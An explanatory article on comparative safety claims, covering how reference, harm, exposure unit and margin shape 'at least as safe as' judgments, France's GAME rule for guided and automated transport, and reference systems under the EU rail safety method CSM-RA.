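# Comparative Safety Claims: GAME, Positive Risk Balance and Marginal Risk

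## What a claim of "at least as safe as" compares

A comparative safety claim is a claim that a system's risk is no higher than that of a stated or implied reference. The reference may be one particular system, such as a metro line that has run for twenty years, or a whole population, such as the human drivers of a city. The reference's level of risk is the baseline. In France, a rule called GAME requires a new transport system to be at least as safe overall as comparable existing ones. Developers and regulators of automated cars speak of a positive risk balance against human driving. Some AI companies argue about marginal risk, the risk that releasing a model adds to what exists without it.

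A claim that one thing is "at least as safe as" another depends on the choice of reference, harm and unit. People often accept these choices without noticing, and another reasonable choice can turn the same claim from true to false. The robotaxi company Waymo acknowledged in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) that many people assert that automated vehicles must be "at least as safe as a human driver", but that working out what that goal means and how to measure it can be very difficult. The Virginia Tech dissertation *Exploring the Potential Safety Impact of Automated Driving Systems Using Naturalistic Data* (2026) still counts finding an appropriate human reference among the open challenges.

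### Hazard, risk, exposure and rate

Safety engineers distinguish between "hazard" and "risk", although the words mean much the same thing in everyday English. A hazard is something that can cause harm, and a risk combines the likelihood of that harm with its severity. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives water on a staircase as an example of a hazard. The size of the risk depends on how many people use the stairs, whether there is a handrail, and how far they would fall. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) defines risk as the chance that someone or something of value will suffer "in a stipulated way", so there is no risk to compare until someone has named the harm.

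Twelve crashes in a year means little without the exposure, which is the amount of activity over which the crashes occurred. Twelve crashes in ten thousand kilometres is a far higher rate than twelve in ten million. Engineers measure exposure in vehicle-kilometres, passenger-kilometres, operating hours or another unit that suits the system, and divide harm by exposure to get a rate.

Safety rates are easier to compare when they are stated as harm per unit of exposure, such as crashes per mile, rather than as miles per crash. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations from researchers at universities, insurers and automated-vehicle companies, illustrates this with two automated systems. The first drives 1 million miles per crash, against a human benchmark of 750,000, and the second drives 500,000, against a benchmark of 250,000. The gap is 250,000 miles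 in both cases, but the first system has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and the second has 50% fewer.

A rate is evidence for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The main claim of a safety case can be a comparison, but it doesn't have to be. An absolute limit caps the risk at a fixed number, whatever other systems do. For example, HSE suggests that a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, is generally unacceptable. The duty to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) requires whoever creates a risk to take each further precaution unless the money, time or trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

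A system can be at least as safe as the one it replaces and still fail both of these tests. Suppose an old cable car kills 1 in 5,000 of its regular riders each year. A replacement that kills at the same rate passes the comparison, but its risk is twice the maximum that HSE would tolerate for the public. If a cheap brake upgrade would have halved the deaths, the replacement also fails the ALARP test.

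### The parts of a complete claim

In symbols the claim is short:

R_new ≤ R_ref + margin

R_new is the risk of the new system, R_ref is the baseline risk, and the margin is how far R_new may exceed R_ref. The inequality has a definite meaning only if whoever makes the claim states the system and its conditions of use, the reference, the harm counted, the unit of exposure, the people covered, the date of the baseline, the method for summing hazards, the margin and the confidence.

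R_new depends on how a machine is used as well as on the machine itself. A shuttle that drives slowly on dry streets with an attendant on board has a different risk from the same shuttle at night, in rain, with nobody to press the stop button. Scanlon and colleagues therefore require researchers to specify where the vehicles drove and whether a human operator was present. They also consider it inappropriate to draw conclusions about driverless service from supervised tests, because the supervisor can take over. Software changes too, so a rate measured on last year's version may not apply to the current one.

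R_ref has the same problem. "Human drivers" includes the drunk, the exhausted and the newly licensed. In the 2020 document, Waymo was looking for something narrower, the behaviour of a "nominal safe driver" in certain situations. R_ref also depends on when it was measured, because roads and cars change. A baseline from ten years ago can differ from last year's even when both describe the average driver of the same city.

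Most of the hidden choices are in the definition of R, which both sides share. One choice is which harms to count. Deaths, injuries and dented bumpers give different rates, which don't rise and fall together. Minor crashes are common enough to give firm statistics early, but Scanlon and colleagues warn against using them to forecast deaths. Severe crashes have their own mix of causes, so a given percentage fall in minor crashes does not imply the same fall in fatal ones. Another choice is whose harm to count. A rate that covers only passengers leaves out cyclists, and even one that covers everyone can improve while cyclists fare worse.

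Adding up different harms takes a further decision. The usual recipe, as Laird, in *Risk Assessment and Occupational Health*, describes it, multiplies the probability of each possible event by its consequences and sums the products:

R = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + p₃c₃ + …

Adding up the consequences c requires putting them all on one scale. HSE wrote in 2001 that no generally agreed weights existed for such sums, and gave as examples the death of a child compared with that of an elderly person, and death from a dreaded cause such as cancer. The choice of weight, which accident data cannot determine, can decide which system counts as safer. For example, an old system might have 1 death and 100 serious injuries per billion passenger-kilometres, and a new one 2 deaths and 60 serious injuries. If one death weighs as much as w serious injuries, the old system scores w + 100 and the new one 2w + 60. The new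 system is then safer if w is below 40 and more dangerous if w is above 40.

The margin is zero if "at least as safe" is taken literally. A positive margin allows the new system to be slightly worse, and a negative one requires it to be better. The margin can be an absolute difference or a percentage of the baseline. A margin of 0.1 crashes per million kilometres equals a margin of 10% only when the baseline is 1 crash per million kilometres.

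The ≤ sign compares true long-run rates, which nobody knows. A fleet with 2 crashes in its first million kilometres has an observed rate of 2 per million kilometres, but if crashes occur independently and at a steady rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 7.2. A fleet with 200 crashes in 100 million kilometres has the same observed rate, but its interval runs from 1.7 to 2.3. If a claim omits the confidence, it reads the same for both fleets.

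Scanlon and colleagues call the question "Is a particular ADS safer than human drivers?" (an ADS is an automated driving system) "overly broad". They prefer to ask whether a particular system, running with no human behind the wheel, has a lower rate of police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same geographic area. Their question specifies the system, the harm, the population and the place, but the dates, the margin and the confidence still have to come from the rest of the study.

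### A shuttle, two kinds of driver and two units

In a hypothetical city, a driverless shuttle has 2 injury crashes per million kilometres. The city's drivers as a whole have 3, and its sober, attentive drivers have 1.5. In this example, the margin is zero and everyone has driven far enough for the rates to be beyond dispute.

The claim is true when the shuttle is compared with all drivers, because it has a third fewer injury crashes (2 against 3), but false when it is compared with sober, attentive drivers, because it has a third more (2 against 1.5). An operator who advertises the shuttle as "safer than a human driver" and a critic who calls the slogan false can therefore agree on every number and disagree only about which drivers to compare it with.

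Both reference rates are legitimate. The all-driver rate suits a city council that wants to know what happens to injuries when a shuttle replaces an average car on the same streets. The rate for sober, attentive drivers suits a resident who never drinks or uses a phone while driving and is deciding whether to leave the car at home. If such drivers cover 90% of the kilometres at that rate, the remaining 10% must have 16.5 injury crashes per million kilometres for the average to reach 3, which means that 10% accounts for more than half of all injury crashes. A shuttle could therefore do better than the all-driver average largely because alcohol never impairs its driving.

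To convert each rate to passenger-kilometres (one person carried one kilometre), we divide it by the average number of people on board. In this example, cars carry an average of 1.5 people, including the driver, regardless of who is driving. The shuttle averages 4 people once it is popular, but only 0.5 in its first winter, when it often runs empty.

| Injury crashes | Shuttle | All drivers | Sober, attentive drivers |
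|---|---|---|---|
| Per million vehicle-kilometres | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Per million passenger-kilometres, popular shuttle | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Per million passenger-kilometres, first winter | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Per passenger-kilometre, the popular shuttle is safer than both groups of drivers and the empty one is more dangerous than both, although it drives the same way in both cases. The shuttle has the lowest rate of the three if it carries more than 2 people on average and the highest if it carries fewer than 1. In between, the result is the same as for vehicle-kilometres. Passenger-kilometres are a sensible unit for someone planning how to get a thousand commuters across town with the fewest crashes, but a poor one for measuring the risk to pedestrians, because a full shuttle is no less dangerous to them than an empty one.

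Two crash rates may not be comparable if crashes were counted differently for each. An operator counts every crash that its own vehicles are in, while a city's statistics may count a collision between two cars as one crash, not one for each vehicle. Scanlon and colleagues report that, across the United States, the rate per vehicle involved is 1.8 times the rate per crash. If the invented city had counted collisions, and the same factor applied there, the human figures to compare with the shuttle's 2 would be 5.4 and 2.7, and the shuttle's rate would be lower than even the careful drivers' rate.

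American coal mining went through a reversal of this sort between 1950 and 1970. Deaths per million tons of coal fell from 1.15 to 0.42, while deaths per thousand miners rose from 1.33 to 1.81. This happened because new machinery let mines produce slightly more coal (603 million tons, up from 516 million) with far fewer workers (144,000, down from 483,000). At these per-miner rates, total deaths fell from roughly 640 a year to 260, but the job became about a third more dangerous for the remaining miners.

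Laird took the case from the risk analysts Crouch and Wilson, who advised giving the decision-maker both figures and letting them choose. Laird objected first that nothing in this method ensures an analyst will think of all the relevant ways to present the data. The second objection was that Crouch and Wilson had described deaths per ton as more appropriate from the national point of view and deaths per worker as perhaps more relevant to a labor leader, which makes the distribution of risk sound like a special interest. The second objection seems stronger, because an analyst can use a checklist to find other denominators but not to decide between deaths per ton of coal and deaths per miner per year.

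### Why regulators compare at all

Agreeing on a fixed number for acceptable risk is also difficult. In *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) argued that people never accept a risk in isolation. They choose among options, each with its own benefits, costs and uncertainties, so "no single all-purpose number" expresses the acceptable risk for a society. An existing system can provide a target instead, because it has already been approved, people already ride it, and its accident records show how safe it has been. This assumes, as Haugen and Rausand put it in *Risk acceptance criteria*, that risks society has already accepted, if only implicitly, should be acceptable in the future too.

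Absolute limits rest on the same assumption more than their form suggests. HSE proposes to treat the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. This criterion is based on the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where government ministers had judged the risk remaining after improvements to be just tolerable. HSE likewise defends its threshold for a "broadly acceptable" risk, a 1 in a million chance of death per year, by pointing out that people accept as much or more from gas, electricity and air travel. A reader who sees only the fixed number cannot judge whether the reference system behind it was a good one.

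A comparison can also be stricter than a limit. HSE remarks that its upper limits for individual risk "rarely bite", since most British industries do much better. An operator far below the limit could become less safe for years without breaching it, but would immediately breach a rule of "no worse than now".

Comparisons appear inside other regimes for similar reasons. Under ALARP, HSE expects firms to follow recognised good practice, and a firm that wants to do something different has to show that its measures are at least as effective. The safety engineer Koopman lists a German counterpart, *mindestens gleiche Sicherheit* ("at least the same safety"), which calls for an explicit safety argument whenever someone deviates from accepted practice. These comparisons only set one measure against another, and they are easier to check than a claim about a whole transport system.

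The word "accepted" is the weak point. HSE calls a risk "tolerable" when society is willing to live with it to secure certain benefits and is confident that somebody is controlling it properly. A baseline includes the level of risk but not those benefits. Passengers who put up with the risk of an old ferry because it was the only way across the river have not agreed to the same risk on a new ferry that runs beside a bridge.

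## The French GAME principle and its rules for choosing a reference system

The French rule GAME, short for *globalement au moins équivalent* ("overall at least equivalent"), applies to metros, tramways and driverless bus routes, among other systems. Its older name is GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"). CENELEC, the European standards body for electrical engineering, treats the two as one in *Railway applications* (2007), its guide to the rail safety standard EN 50126, under the heading "The GAMAB (GAME) principle".

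French law makes GAME compulsory, but the standards leave it optional. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2017), the second part of the current EN 50126, covers it in an annex together with ALARP and minimum endogenous mortality, a criterion based on natural death rates. IEC's *Railway applications* (2025), the international version, gives all three as examples of risk acceptance criteria. Neither document sets a safety target for any railway.

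### How the legal test changed

A French decree of May 2003 on guided public transport, which includes metros and trams, required a new or modified system to be at least equivalent in overall safety to the existing level, or to existing systems providing comparable services. Its text appears in *Principe « GAME » (Globalement Au Moins Équivalent)* (2011), a guide from STRMTG, the state's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport. The decree did not mention the age of the existing systems or what engineers had learned since building them, so a faithful copy of a forty-year-old tramway could in principle have satisfied its wording.

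The test now in force comes from the prime minister's *Décret n° 2017-440 du 30 mars 2017* (2017). Under article 3, whoever designs, builds or modifies a system must keep its overall safety at least equivalent to either the existing level, allowing for developments in good practice, or the level achieved by comparable systems or subsystems, allowing for operating experience with them. Good practice (*règles de l'art*) means standards, technical guides and official recommendations. STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a newer guide for metros, tramways and some smaller railways, applies both allowances whichever level a project chooses. When the baseline is an old line, it is therefore that line as engineers would judge it today, taking into account its accident record and outdated features.

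Article 3 protects passengers, operating staff and third parties such as pedestrians. STRMTG's 2022 guide is slightly narrower. It covers drivers, because they are on board, but not the health and safety of operating and maintenance workers as such. A project could therefore pass its GAME demonstration with a depot that is more dangerous for mechanics than the old one, and other rules would have to prevent that.

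Automated road transport has its own version of the test, in article R. 3152-2 of the transport code. It applies to highly or fully automated vehicles that run on predefined routes or in predefined zones, together with their remote-control installations and operating rules. STRMTG's November guide for these systems, *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025), reproduces the article. The comparison is the same as for trams, including the use of good practice and operating experience. Projects must also allow for reasonably foreseeable traffic conditions on the route or in the zone. If no comparable system exists, the article permits a specific safety study. According to the French carmakers' association, CCFA (2026), France's automated-driving rules took effect on 1 September 2022 and were extended to road freight in November 2024.

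The rules for the national rail network no longer have a separate article on GAME. The railway safety authority EPSF explains in *Arrêté du 9 décembre 2021* (2022) that the ministry dropped the article because higher-ranking European and French texts already forbid any decline in safety. Railway companies now use the risk assessment method in EU Regulation 402/2013 to show that safety has not declined.

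### Three ways to demonstrate equivalence

A project can satisfy this comparative rule without naming any reference system. It must first follow binding technical regulations. For everything else, STRMTG accepts three kinds of demonstration, alone or in combination: conformity to recognised rules, comparison with an existing system, and explicit risk analysis. The guides are not binding, but a project that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. A project may also propose another method, which an independent assessor must then evaluate.

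Conformity to a standard is the simplest approach. A model table in the 2022 guide uses obstruction detection in train doors as an example. The project cites the European door standard EN 14752, attaches a document that proves conformity, and closes the item without checking how often the doors of an existing metro have trapped passengers. STRMTG treats such standards as the minimum level of safety that it accepts without further justification. A project that prefers another solution has to show that its requirements are equivalent.

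A project is judged by the standards in force when it settles how it will demonstrate safety, normally in a preliminary safety file submitted before construction. A line that takes six years to build can therefore be judged by the earlier standards even if they have become stricter by the time it opens. Two rules limit this delay. Under the 2017 decree, approval of the preliminary file lapses if work does not start within two years. In the road guide, STRMTG keeps to the earlier standards only if the decision to start service follows within a reasonable time.

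When no recognised rule covers a point, developers can compare the new system with an existing one. In French this is called *approche par écarts*, an approach by differences, because it concentrates on how the two systems differ. It appeals to developers because they don't have to repeat a safety demonstration that someone has already made.

Explicit risk analysis is for innovations and new designs that have neither an applicable rule nor an acceptable reference, though a project may also choose it when a reference is available. Engineers examine each potential accident, such as a derailment, a collision or a fire, and show that the system meets a safety objective fixed in advance. For automated road transport, STRMTG lets them use a standard from another field. A designer might apply a railway fire protection standard to a driverless bus, after showing that it covers the exact hazard, including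 anything that makes the hazard worse on a bus with no staff. Where no such standard fits, the designer sets an objective from the accident records of other kinds of transport already in service, so the new system is still compared with existing ones even when it has no direct counterpart.

The road guide applies these methods hazard by hazard and gives priority to conformity. A single driverless bus could rely on a standard for its doors, a comparison for its emergency intercom and an explicit analysis for its driving software. Conformity shows that the doors meet the standard, but whether they are as safe as existing doors depends on the quality of that standard. Only the comparison directly assesses the new intercom against an existing one.

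### The comparison, step by step

Suppose a French city wants trams with an automatic brake that reacts to obstacles on the track, no standard covers such brakes, and another French city has used one for four years. STRMTG applies the term "reference system" to parts as well as whole networks, so the second city's brake can be the reference even if its trams differ in other ways.

The first step is to choose the reference and have the state's safety services accept it. The choice must be final by the time of the preliminary safety file, which the prefect, the state's local representative, must approve before construction begins. This prevents a project team from building first and then looking for an existing system that is no safer than its own.

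The project must then thoroughly document the reference system's exact configuration, its limits, and the conditions under which it is safe. These conditions include exported requirements, which are duties that a design passes on to the people who operate and maintain it. For example, the brake might be safe only if staff clean its sensors every week and drivers stay below 50 km/h.

After describing both systems, the engineers list every difference between them in technology, use and maintenance. They also have to justify their claim that the list is complete. For example, the first city might have a steeper street, more snow and a plan to clean the sensors once a month.

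Finally, the project evaluates each difference and treats it where necessary. It might lower the speed limit on the steep street, add a heater against the snow and return to weekly cleaning. The road guide is stricter on this step. In 2022 STRMTG asked for an evaluation and, "le cas échéant" (where applicable), measures that justify meeting the GAME criterion. In 2025 it asked projects to demonstrate, for each difference, that the measures guarantee no loss of safety relative to the reference.

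The list of differences is the weakest part of the procedure, because a project can only prove that it has dealt with differences somebody has noticed. If the engineers in the example forget that the first city's trams share their track with buses, they can do the rest of the demonstration flawlessly and still miss the main danger. STRMTG partly guards against this by requiring the safety file to describe the whole new system, not just the differences, so that an assessor might spot what the list left out.

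That assessor is an *organisme qualifié*, a body with state approval or formal accreditation. Under article 16 of the 2017 decree, it must be independent of the project's client, designers, builders and operator, and nobody may assess a system they helped to design, build or operate in the previous five years. Under article 4, however, the applicant appoints the assessor. The prefect still decides whether the line may open. If the prefect does not answer within three months of receiving a complete file, the application is legally considered refused.

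### Which systems may serve as a reference

STRMTG considers the choice of reference essential because it sets the level of safety to reach, and the guides restrict that choice in several ways.

The reference must have run for at least two years with favourable experience. In its 2011 guide, STRMTG asked only that the system already be in operation. The 2022 guide also recommends a system that entered service recently, which discourages projects from choosing the oldest and most lenient reference available. The road guide also allows a system that has since closed, provided it ran for two years.

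The reference system must also be of the same type as the new one and work in similar conditions. A metro is compared with a metro and a tramway with a tramway, although STRMTG allows adaptations for functions that several types share. Cars are not an acceptable baseline for a tram, and a project may not count the road accidents it prevents when drivers switch to the tram as a safety benefit. Street layout is harder to compare because a tram's safety at a particular junction depends on local traffic, speeds and road users. The 2022 guide acknowledges that a "comparable system" does not always make sense for layout. For automated road transport, STRMTG considers every route unique and requires a safety analysis of each one, whatever method the project uses for the vehicle.

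Even when the reference system has a good safety record, the project has to identify every gap between current good practice and the rules that the system's designers followed, and then close or justify each one. If the brake in the second city predates a new recommendation on sensor redundancy, the first city has to follow the recommendation or justify not doing so, even though four years of service revealed no problem. When a project modifies only part of a system, STRMTG's road guide applies the updated rules to that part alone, so an operator that replaces a bus's sensors doesn't have to modernise its doors.

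The last restriction is that the reference should be in France or, failing that, in another EU country or a state with equivalent technical and safety rules. STRMTG presumes that a French system is acceptable if its record is favourable and the project has dealt with changes in good practice. A foreign system qualifies on similar terms if an independent body with French approval or accreditation has assessed it against criteria that the French authorities recognise. If any of these conditions is not met, the state's safety services decide case by case. For automated road transport, STRMTG gives that decision to the assessor, whose opinion then goes to STRMTG.

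These rules leave a new technology with few possible references. The road guide normally requires an automated road system to use another automated road system as its reference, and a French reference must have gone through the assessment in the transport code. France's rules took effect in September 2022, so a system that entered service under them could not complete two years of service before September 2024. Early projects therefore had to use a foreign reference, rely on recognised standards or carry out an explicit risk analysis.

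### Safety levels, not copies

STRMTG explains that GAME legally requires a comparison of levels of safety and not only of the systems themselves, so copying an existing system may not be enough. An identical tram is less safe on a street with twice as many pedestrians, and an operator who moves it there has to make up the difference. A tram with a completely different braking system can be equivalent if it protects people just as well.

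The other passage covers reference systems whose safety is unsatisfactory. Showing that a new system is equivalent to one of these cannot justify opening it, and STRMTG concludes that conformity with a system already in service is not necessarily enough for authorisation. GAME is therefore not a pure comparison. An applicant might prove that its new funfair-style monorail is as safe as an existing one and still be refused authorisation because the existing one isn't safe enough.

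Applying that safeguard requires a standard of "good enough" that does not come from the reference itself. In 2011 STRMTG wrote that a reference should reflect a high-level safety objective. The 2022 and 2025 guides still require a reference to be relevant "en termes d'objectif de sécurité" (in terms of its safety objective), but omit that explanation. The remaining standards are current good practice, which is fairly concrete, and favourable experience, which is a modest test.

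### How far the rules can stretch

STRMTG's glossary defines favourable experience as experience that has not revealed a safety defect through an accident or near-accident. The definition includes no rate or unit of exposure, so a busy line and one with three trams a day both qualify after two uneventful years. An accident counts against a system only if it reveals a defect. On a literal reading, a tramway that often hits pedestrians keeps its favourable record if investigators blame the pedestrians each time.

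Two years is also short for rare events. Suppose one metro has a serious accident every 10 years on average and another every 100 years. If accidents occur independently and at a steady rate, the first has an 82% chance of going two years without one, and the second a 98% chance. A clean record is therefore weak evidence of which metro is safer, even with a tenfold difference in risk. Counting near-accidents makes the test much more useful. If ten occur for every accident, and the operator recognises and reports them all, the first metro has only an 11% chance of a clean record, and the second an 80% chance. The value of the two-year rule thus depends heavily on how honestly and carefully operators report near-accidents.

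A project may also use different references for different subsystems. STRMTG interprets the decree as allowing this because it does not require a single reference, but recommends using few references and paying particular attention to the interfaces between subsystems. The guide states that combining safe subsystems does not prove that the whole system is safe. For example, doors from one metro and platforms from another may each have an excellent safety record but leave a dangerous gap when combined.

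There is a further problem that perfect interfaces would not solve. Take two existing metros, each with 4 injuries per 100 million passenger-kilometres from doors and braking combined:

| Injuries per 100 million passenger-km | Doors | Braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metro X | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Metro Y | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| New line, with X's doors and Y's braking | 3 | 3 | 6 |

If investigators have traced none of these injuries to a defect, both metros have favourable records. Each subsystem of the new line is exactly as safe as its reference, yet the line as a whole causes 50% more injuries than either existing metro. The figures are invented, but the same thing can happen whenever a project can choose a different reference for each subsystem. It can happen even if the developer doesn't intend it, since the cheaper component may often have the weaker record.

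The word "overall" in the legal test should rule this out, and the obvious way to detect it is to add up the risks. But STRMTG considers a purely quantitative demonstration inappropriate for a whole system, because it involves too many complex factors, though it accepts that a quantitative method may be best for something smaller, such as a single function. This caution is reasonable because accidents on any one metro are rare, many hazards have no reliable frequency estimate, and a total that mixes solid figures with guesses can look more exact than it is. The 2022 guide does not exclude a partial calculation as one piece of evidence, and a project that combines references would do well to provide one.

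For a complete metro or tramway, the assessor and the prefect therefore judge whether the system is "at least equivalent". An outsider can check whether the project chose an eligible reference, listed the differences and treated each one, but may find no total to recalculate. The rules also do not require the project to show that the claim would hold against a different reference. An operator renewing an old metro line may compare it with the same line before renewal or with a newer line elsewhere, since article 3 allows either. The duty to account for current good practice brings the two results closer but does not guarantee that they agree.

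The road guide does not repeat the warning against purely quantitative demonstrations. When a driverless system has no suitable reference and no borrowed standard fits, STRMTG allows a numerical objective, such as a maximum number of events per kilometre or per hour, with an extra margin because the technology is new and the public is sensitive to its accidents.

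## Reference systems under the European rail safety method

On France's national rail network, an EU regulation serves the same purpose as GAME does for metros and trams. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) sets out a common safety method for risk evaluation and assessment (CSM-RA) for changes to railways throughout the EU. It replaced a similar regulation from 2009. As in France, companies have three ways to show that a risk is acceptable, but the EU regulation writes the detailed conditions for a comparison into law.

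### Which changes it covers

The regulation calls whoever makes the change the proposer. The proposer is usually a train operator or the company that manages the tracks, but can also be a manufacturer or a maintenance firm. The change may be technical, such as new signalling, or operational, such as new working hours for drivers. Organisational changes count if they could affect operation or maintenance.

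Only a significant change triggers the full process. Unless a national rule determines whether a change is significant, the proposer decides by expert judgement, considering the credible worst case if the system fails, how novel and complex the change is, and whether the proposer could monitor and reverse it. The proposer must also take into account recent safety-related changes that were not significant on their own, which makes it harder to avoid the process by splitting a large change into small ones. If the change is not significant, the regulation requires only documents that justify the decision. Britain's Safety and Reliability Society (SaRS, 2021) adds that the proposer must still identify and control the risks, but doesn't have to appoint an independent assessment body.

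For a significant change, the proposer identifies all reasonably foreseeable hazards and shows that the risks are acceptable, using one or more of three principles:

- A code of practice is a written set of rules, normally one that the rail industry widely recognises, that controls a hazard if people apply it correctly.
- A reference system is a similar system that has proved acceptably safe in use.
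- Explicit risk estimation compares an estimate of the risk from a hazard with a criterion based on EU or national law.

The assessment body checks the work but may not dictate which principle the proposer uses. The proposer does not have to estimate a risk explicitly if a code or a reference system already covers it.

### Section 2.4, clause by clause

Section 2.4 of the regulation's first annex sets out the rules on reference systems. Point 2.4.1 requires the proposer to analyse whether a similar system appropriately covers "one, several or all hazards". The proposer can therefore use a reference system for a single hazard and codes of practice or explicit risk estimation for the others.

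Point 2.4.2 sets four conditions for a reference system. Under condition (a), the system must have been proven acceptably safe in use and must be one that would "therefore still qualify for approval" in the country where the change will take place. The condition sets no maximum accident rate and no minimum period of service, whereas the French guides set a minimum of two years.

The 2009 version, which did not contain the word "therefore", required both an acceptable record and that the system would still qualify for acceptance. *Collection of examples of risk assessments and of some possible tools* (Jovicic, 2009), written for the EU's rail agency, explained why a good record is not enough. An old train control system may have proved itself in use, but newer technology with better safety performance may have superseded it, so proposers should check each time whether it still qualifies. Read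 literally, the 2013 wording treats continued acceptability as a consequence of the good record. The older reading makes more sense because past service cannot show what an authority would approve now. A separate check also slows the drift that can occur when each new system becomes the next reference.

Condition (b) requires similar functions and interfaces, so the reference must do a similar job and connect to similar equipment and people. Condition (c) requires similar operational conditions, and condition (d) requires similar environmental conditions. A level-crossing barrier with a perfect record on a quiet branch line might fail condition (c) on a main line with ten times the traffic, or condition (d) in mountains where ice jams its motor.

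Under point 2.4.3, the risks from the hazards a reference system covers count as acceptable if the reference meets all four conditions. The proposer can derive safety requirements for the new system from the reference's safety analyses or safety records, and must then show that the new system meets them. The European Railway Agency's *Guide for the application of the CSM Regulation* (2022), which explains the 2009 regulation, stresses that proposers must still identify the hazards, because otherwise nobody can check that the reference controls them. A general list is enough where the reference covers every hazard, but the proposer must identify hazards in more detail where the two systems differ.

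Point 2.4.4 requires the proposer to use another reference system, a code of practice or an explicit estimate to demonstrate that, despite those differences, the new system is at least as safe as the reference. If the proposer cannot do so, point 2.4.5 requires additional safety measures for the differences, based on a code of practice or an explicit estimate.

This last clause does not require the additional measures to bring the risk back down to the reference's level, so the comparison is less strict than it looks. Suppose the old equipment fails dangerously once in 10 billion hours and the new equipment, even with an added safeguard, once in 2 billion. The new equipment fails dangerously five times as often, but it still meets the regulation's limit for the most serious failures, which is one in a billion hours. A system can fail the comparison and still be acceptable, unless a national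 rule requires more.

### A cable replaced by radio

One of Jovicic's examples uses all three principles. The company carried out the assessment before the common method existed, and Jovicic included it to show how existing practice compares with the new process.

The existing signalling system had a cable, called a loop, beside the track ahead of a signal. When the stretch of track beyond the signal became free, the loop sent a message that released the signal for the approaching train and extended the train's movement authority, its permission to run up to a certain point. The company planned to send this message by GSM radio instead. The manufacturer considered the change significant, mainly because of its complexity and novelty.

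A group of experts identified the main hazard as a train receiving permission to proceed while the train in front still occupied the track. The loop carried the same hazard, and the project judged the loop's safety acceptable, so the loop became the reference system. The team then analysed how radio differed from the loop.

| Hazard | Principle | Safety measures |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to proceed onto occupied track | Comparison with the loop | Requirements derived from the loop |
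| A hacker sends unsafe information by radio | Code of practice (EN 50159-2) | Encryption and data protection |
| A message arrives late, or the system sends old stored data | Code of practice (EN 50159-2) | Message numbering and time stamps |
| The radio controller fails | Explicit estimate, plus a code for software (EN 50128) | Limit of one failure in a billion hours, and controlled software development |

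An independent third party checked that the change would maintain the same level of safety. Jovicic gives no total risk for either system, and the procedure does not require one, because the loop serves as the reference for the hazard both systems share and standards cover the new hazards. But the loop had no radio link for hackers to attack, so radio can only be worse on that hazard, however good the encryption. The change therefore maintains the same level of safety only if the remaining risk from hacking is negligible or radio is safer in some other respect.

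Deutsche Bahn, the German railway company, used a reference system to set numerical safety requirements for future electronic interlockings, which prevent signals and points from sending trains onto conflicting routes. Its engineers estimated the failure rates of the components in an already approved interlocking and combined them in a fault tree, a diagram of how small failures lead to a hazard. The resulting rate for each hazard became the maximum for later generations. To keep the requirements independent of any particular design, the engineers defined hazards only at the interfaces, such as a wrong output from the interlocking, and counted only technical faults. The baseline was therefore the old system's calculated rate of wrong outputs rather than its recorded rate.

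### Hazard by hazard or in total

Section 2.4 compares a new system with its reference one hazard at a time rather than adding up the risks from all hazards, so an improvement in one place cannot make up for a deterioration in another. If a new train has safer doors than the reference but weaker brakes, the brakes are a deviation and the proposer has to deal with them separately. Proposers can judge several hazards together only under explicit estimation, and only if the risk criterion allows it.

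Total risk can still rise under a hazard-by-hazard comparison if the proposer takes references from different systems, as with the invented metro line that combined one network's doors with another's brakes. It cannot rise if every part is at least as safe as the part it replaces and the parts still work together as before. In another of Jovicic's examples, a freight operator applied this rule to the subsystems of a new wagon and also estimated the risk of the whole wagon.

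Jovicic recommends matching the analysis to the size of the change. A proposer can change a type of axle without evaluating the risk of the entire railway, but a large change also needs a check that it is acceptable as a whole. The regulation makes the proposer responsible for integrating the new system into the railway, but section 2.4 does not require an estimate of total risk.

A Swedish guideline for new railway tunnels requires rail traffic in tunnels to be as safe per kilometre as on open track, excluding level crossings. Designers add up the consequences of derailments, fires, collisions and other accidents, and compare the total with this single criterion. The guideline expresses the criterion as a curve that limits the frequency of accidents according to how many people they kill. The curve is based on Swedish accident history and extends to accidents worse than any in the statistics.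 Since the guideline sets no separate limit for each type of accident, a tunnel could have a higher fire risk than open track if its other risks were lower, though separate rules on escape and rescue restrict this. Excluding level crossings makes the test stricter. Tunnels have no level crossings, so including those accidents in the baseline would allow more dangerous tunnels to pass.

### When no reference fits

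When neither a code nor a reference system covers a hazard, the proposer has to estimate the risk explicitly. For failures of technical systems, the regulation provides fixed limits called harmonised design targets. The 2009 regulation had one such limit, for failures with catastrophic consequences, and an amendment in 2015 introduced the present two:

- If a failure could directly cause a catastrophic accident, which typically affects many people and kills several, it may occur at most 10⁻⁹ times per operating hour.
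- If a failure could directly cause a critical accident, which typically affects very few people and kills at least one, it may occur at most 10⁻⁷ times per operating hour.

"Directly" means that no other failure has to occur first. A proposer who demonstrates the required rate need not reduce the risk further if the other conditions for safe design and integration are met.

For a single unit in continuous operation, 10⁻⁹ per hour is one failure in about 114,000 years, and 10⁻⁷ is one in about 1,140 years. For a fleet of 1,000 trains that each run for 5,000 hours a year, the stricter limit allows one failure every 200 years and the other allows one every two years. The limits apply to each function separately, so a train with several critical functions may fail more often than that.

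The design targets apply to electrical, electronic and programmable systems, but not to purely mechanical parts or human error. Member states are not allowed to use them as targets for their whole railway. Software faults that recur whenever the same conditions arise are hard to express as a rate per hour, so the regulation requires quality processes to control them. Many hazards without a suitable reference system therefore have no harmonised numerical target.

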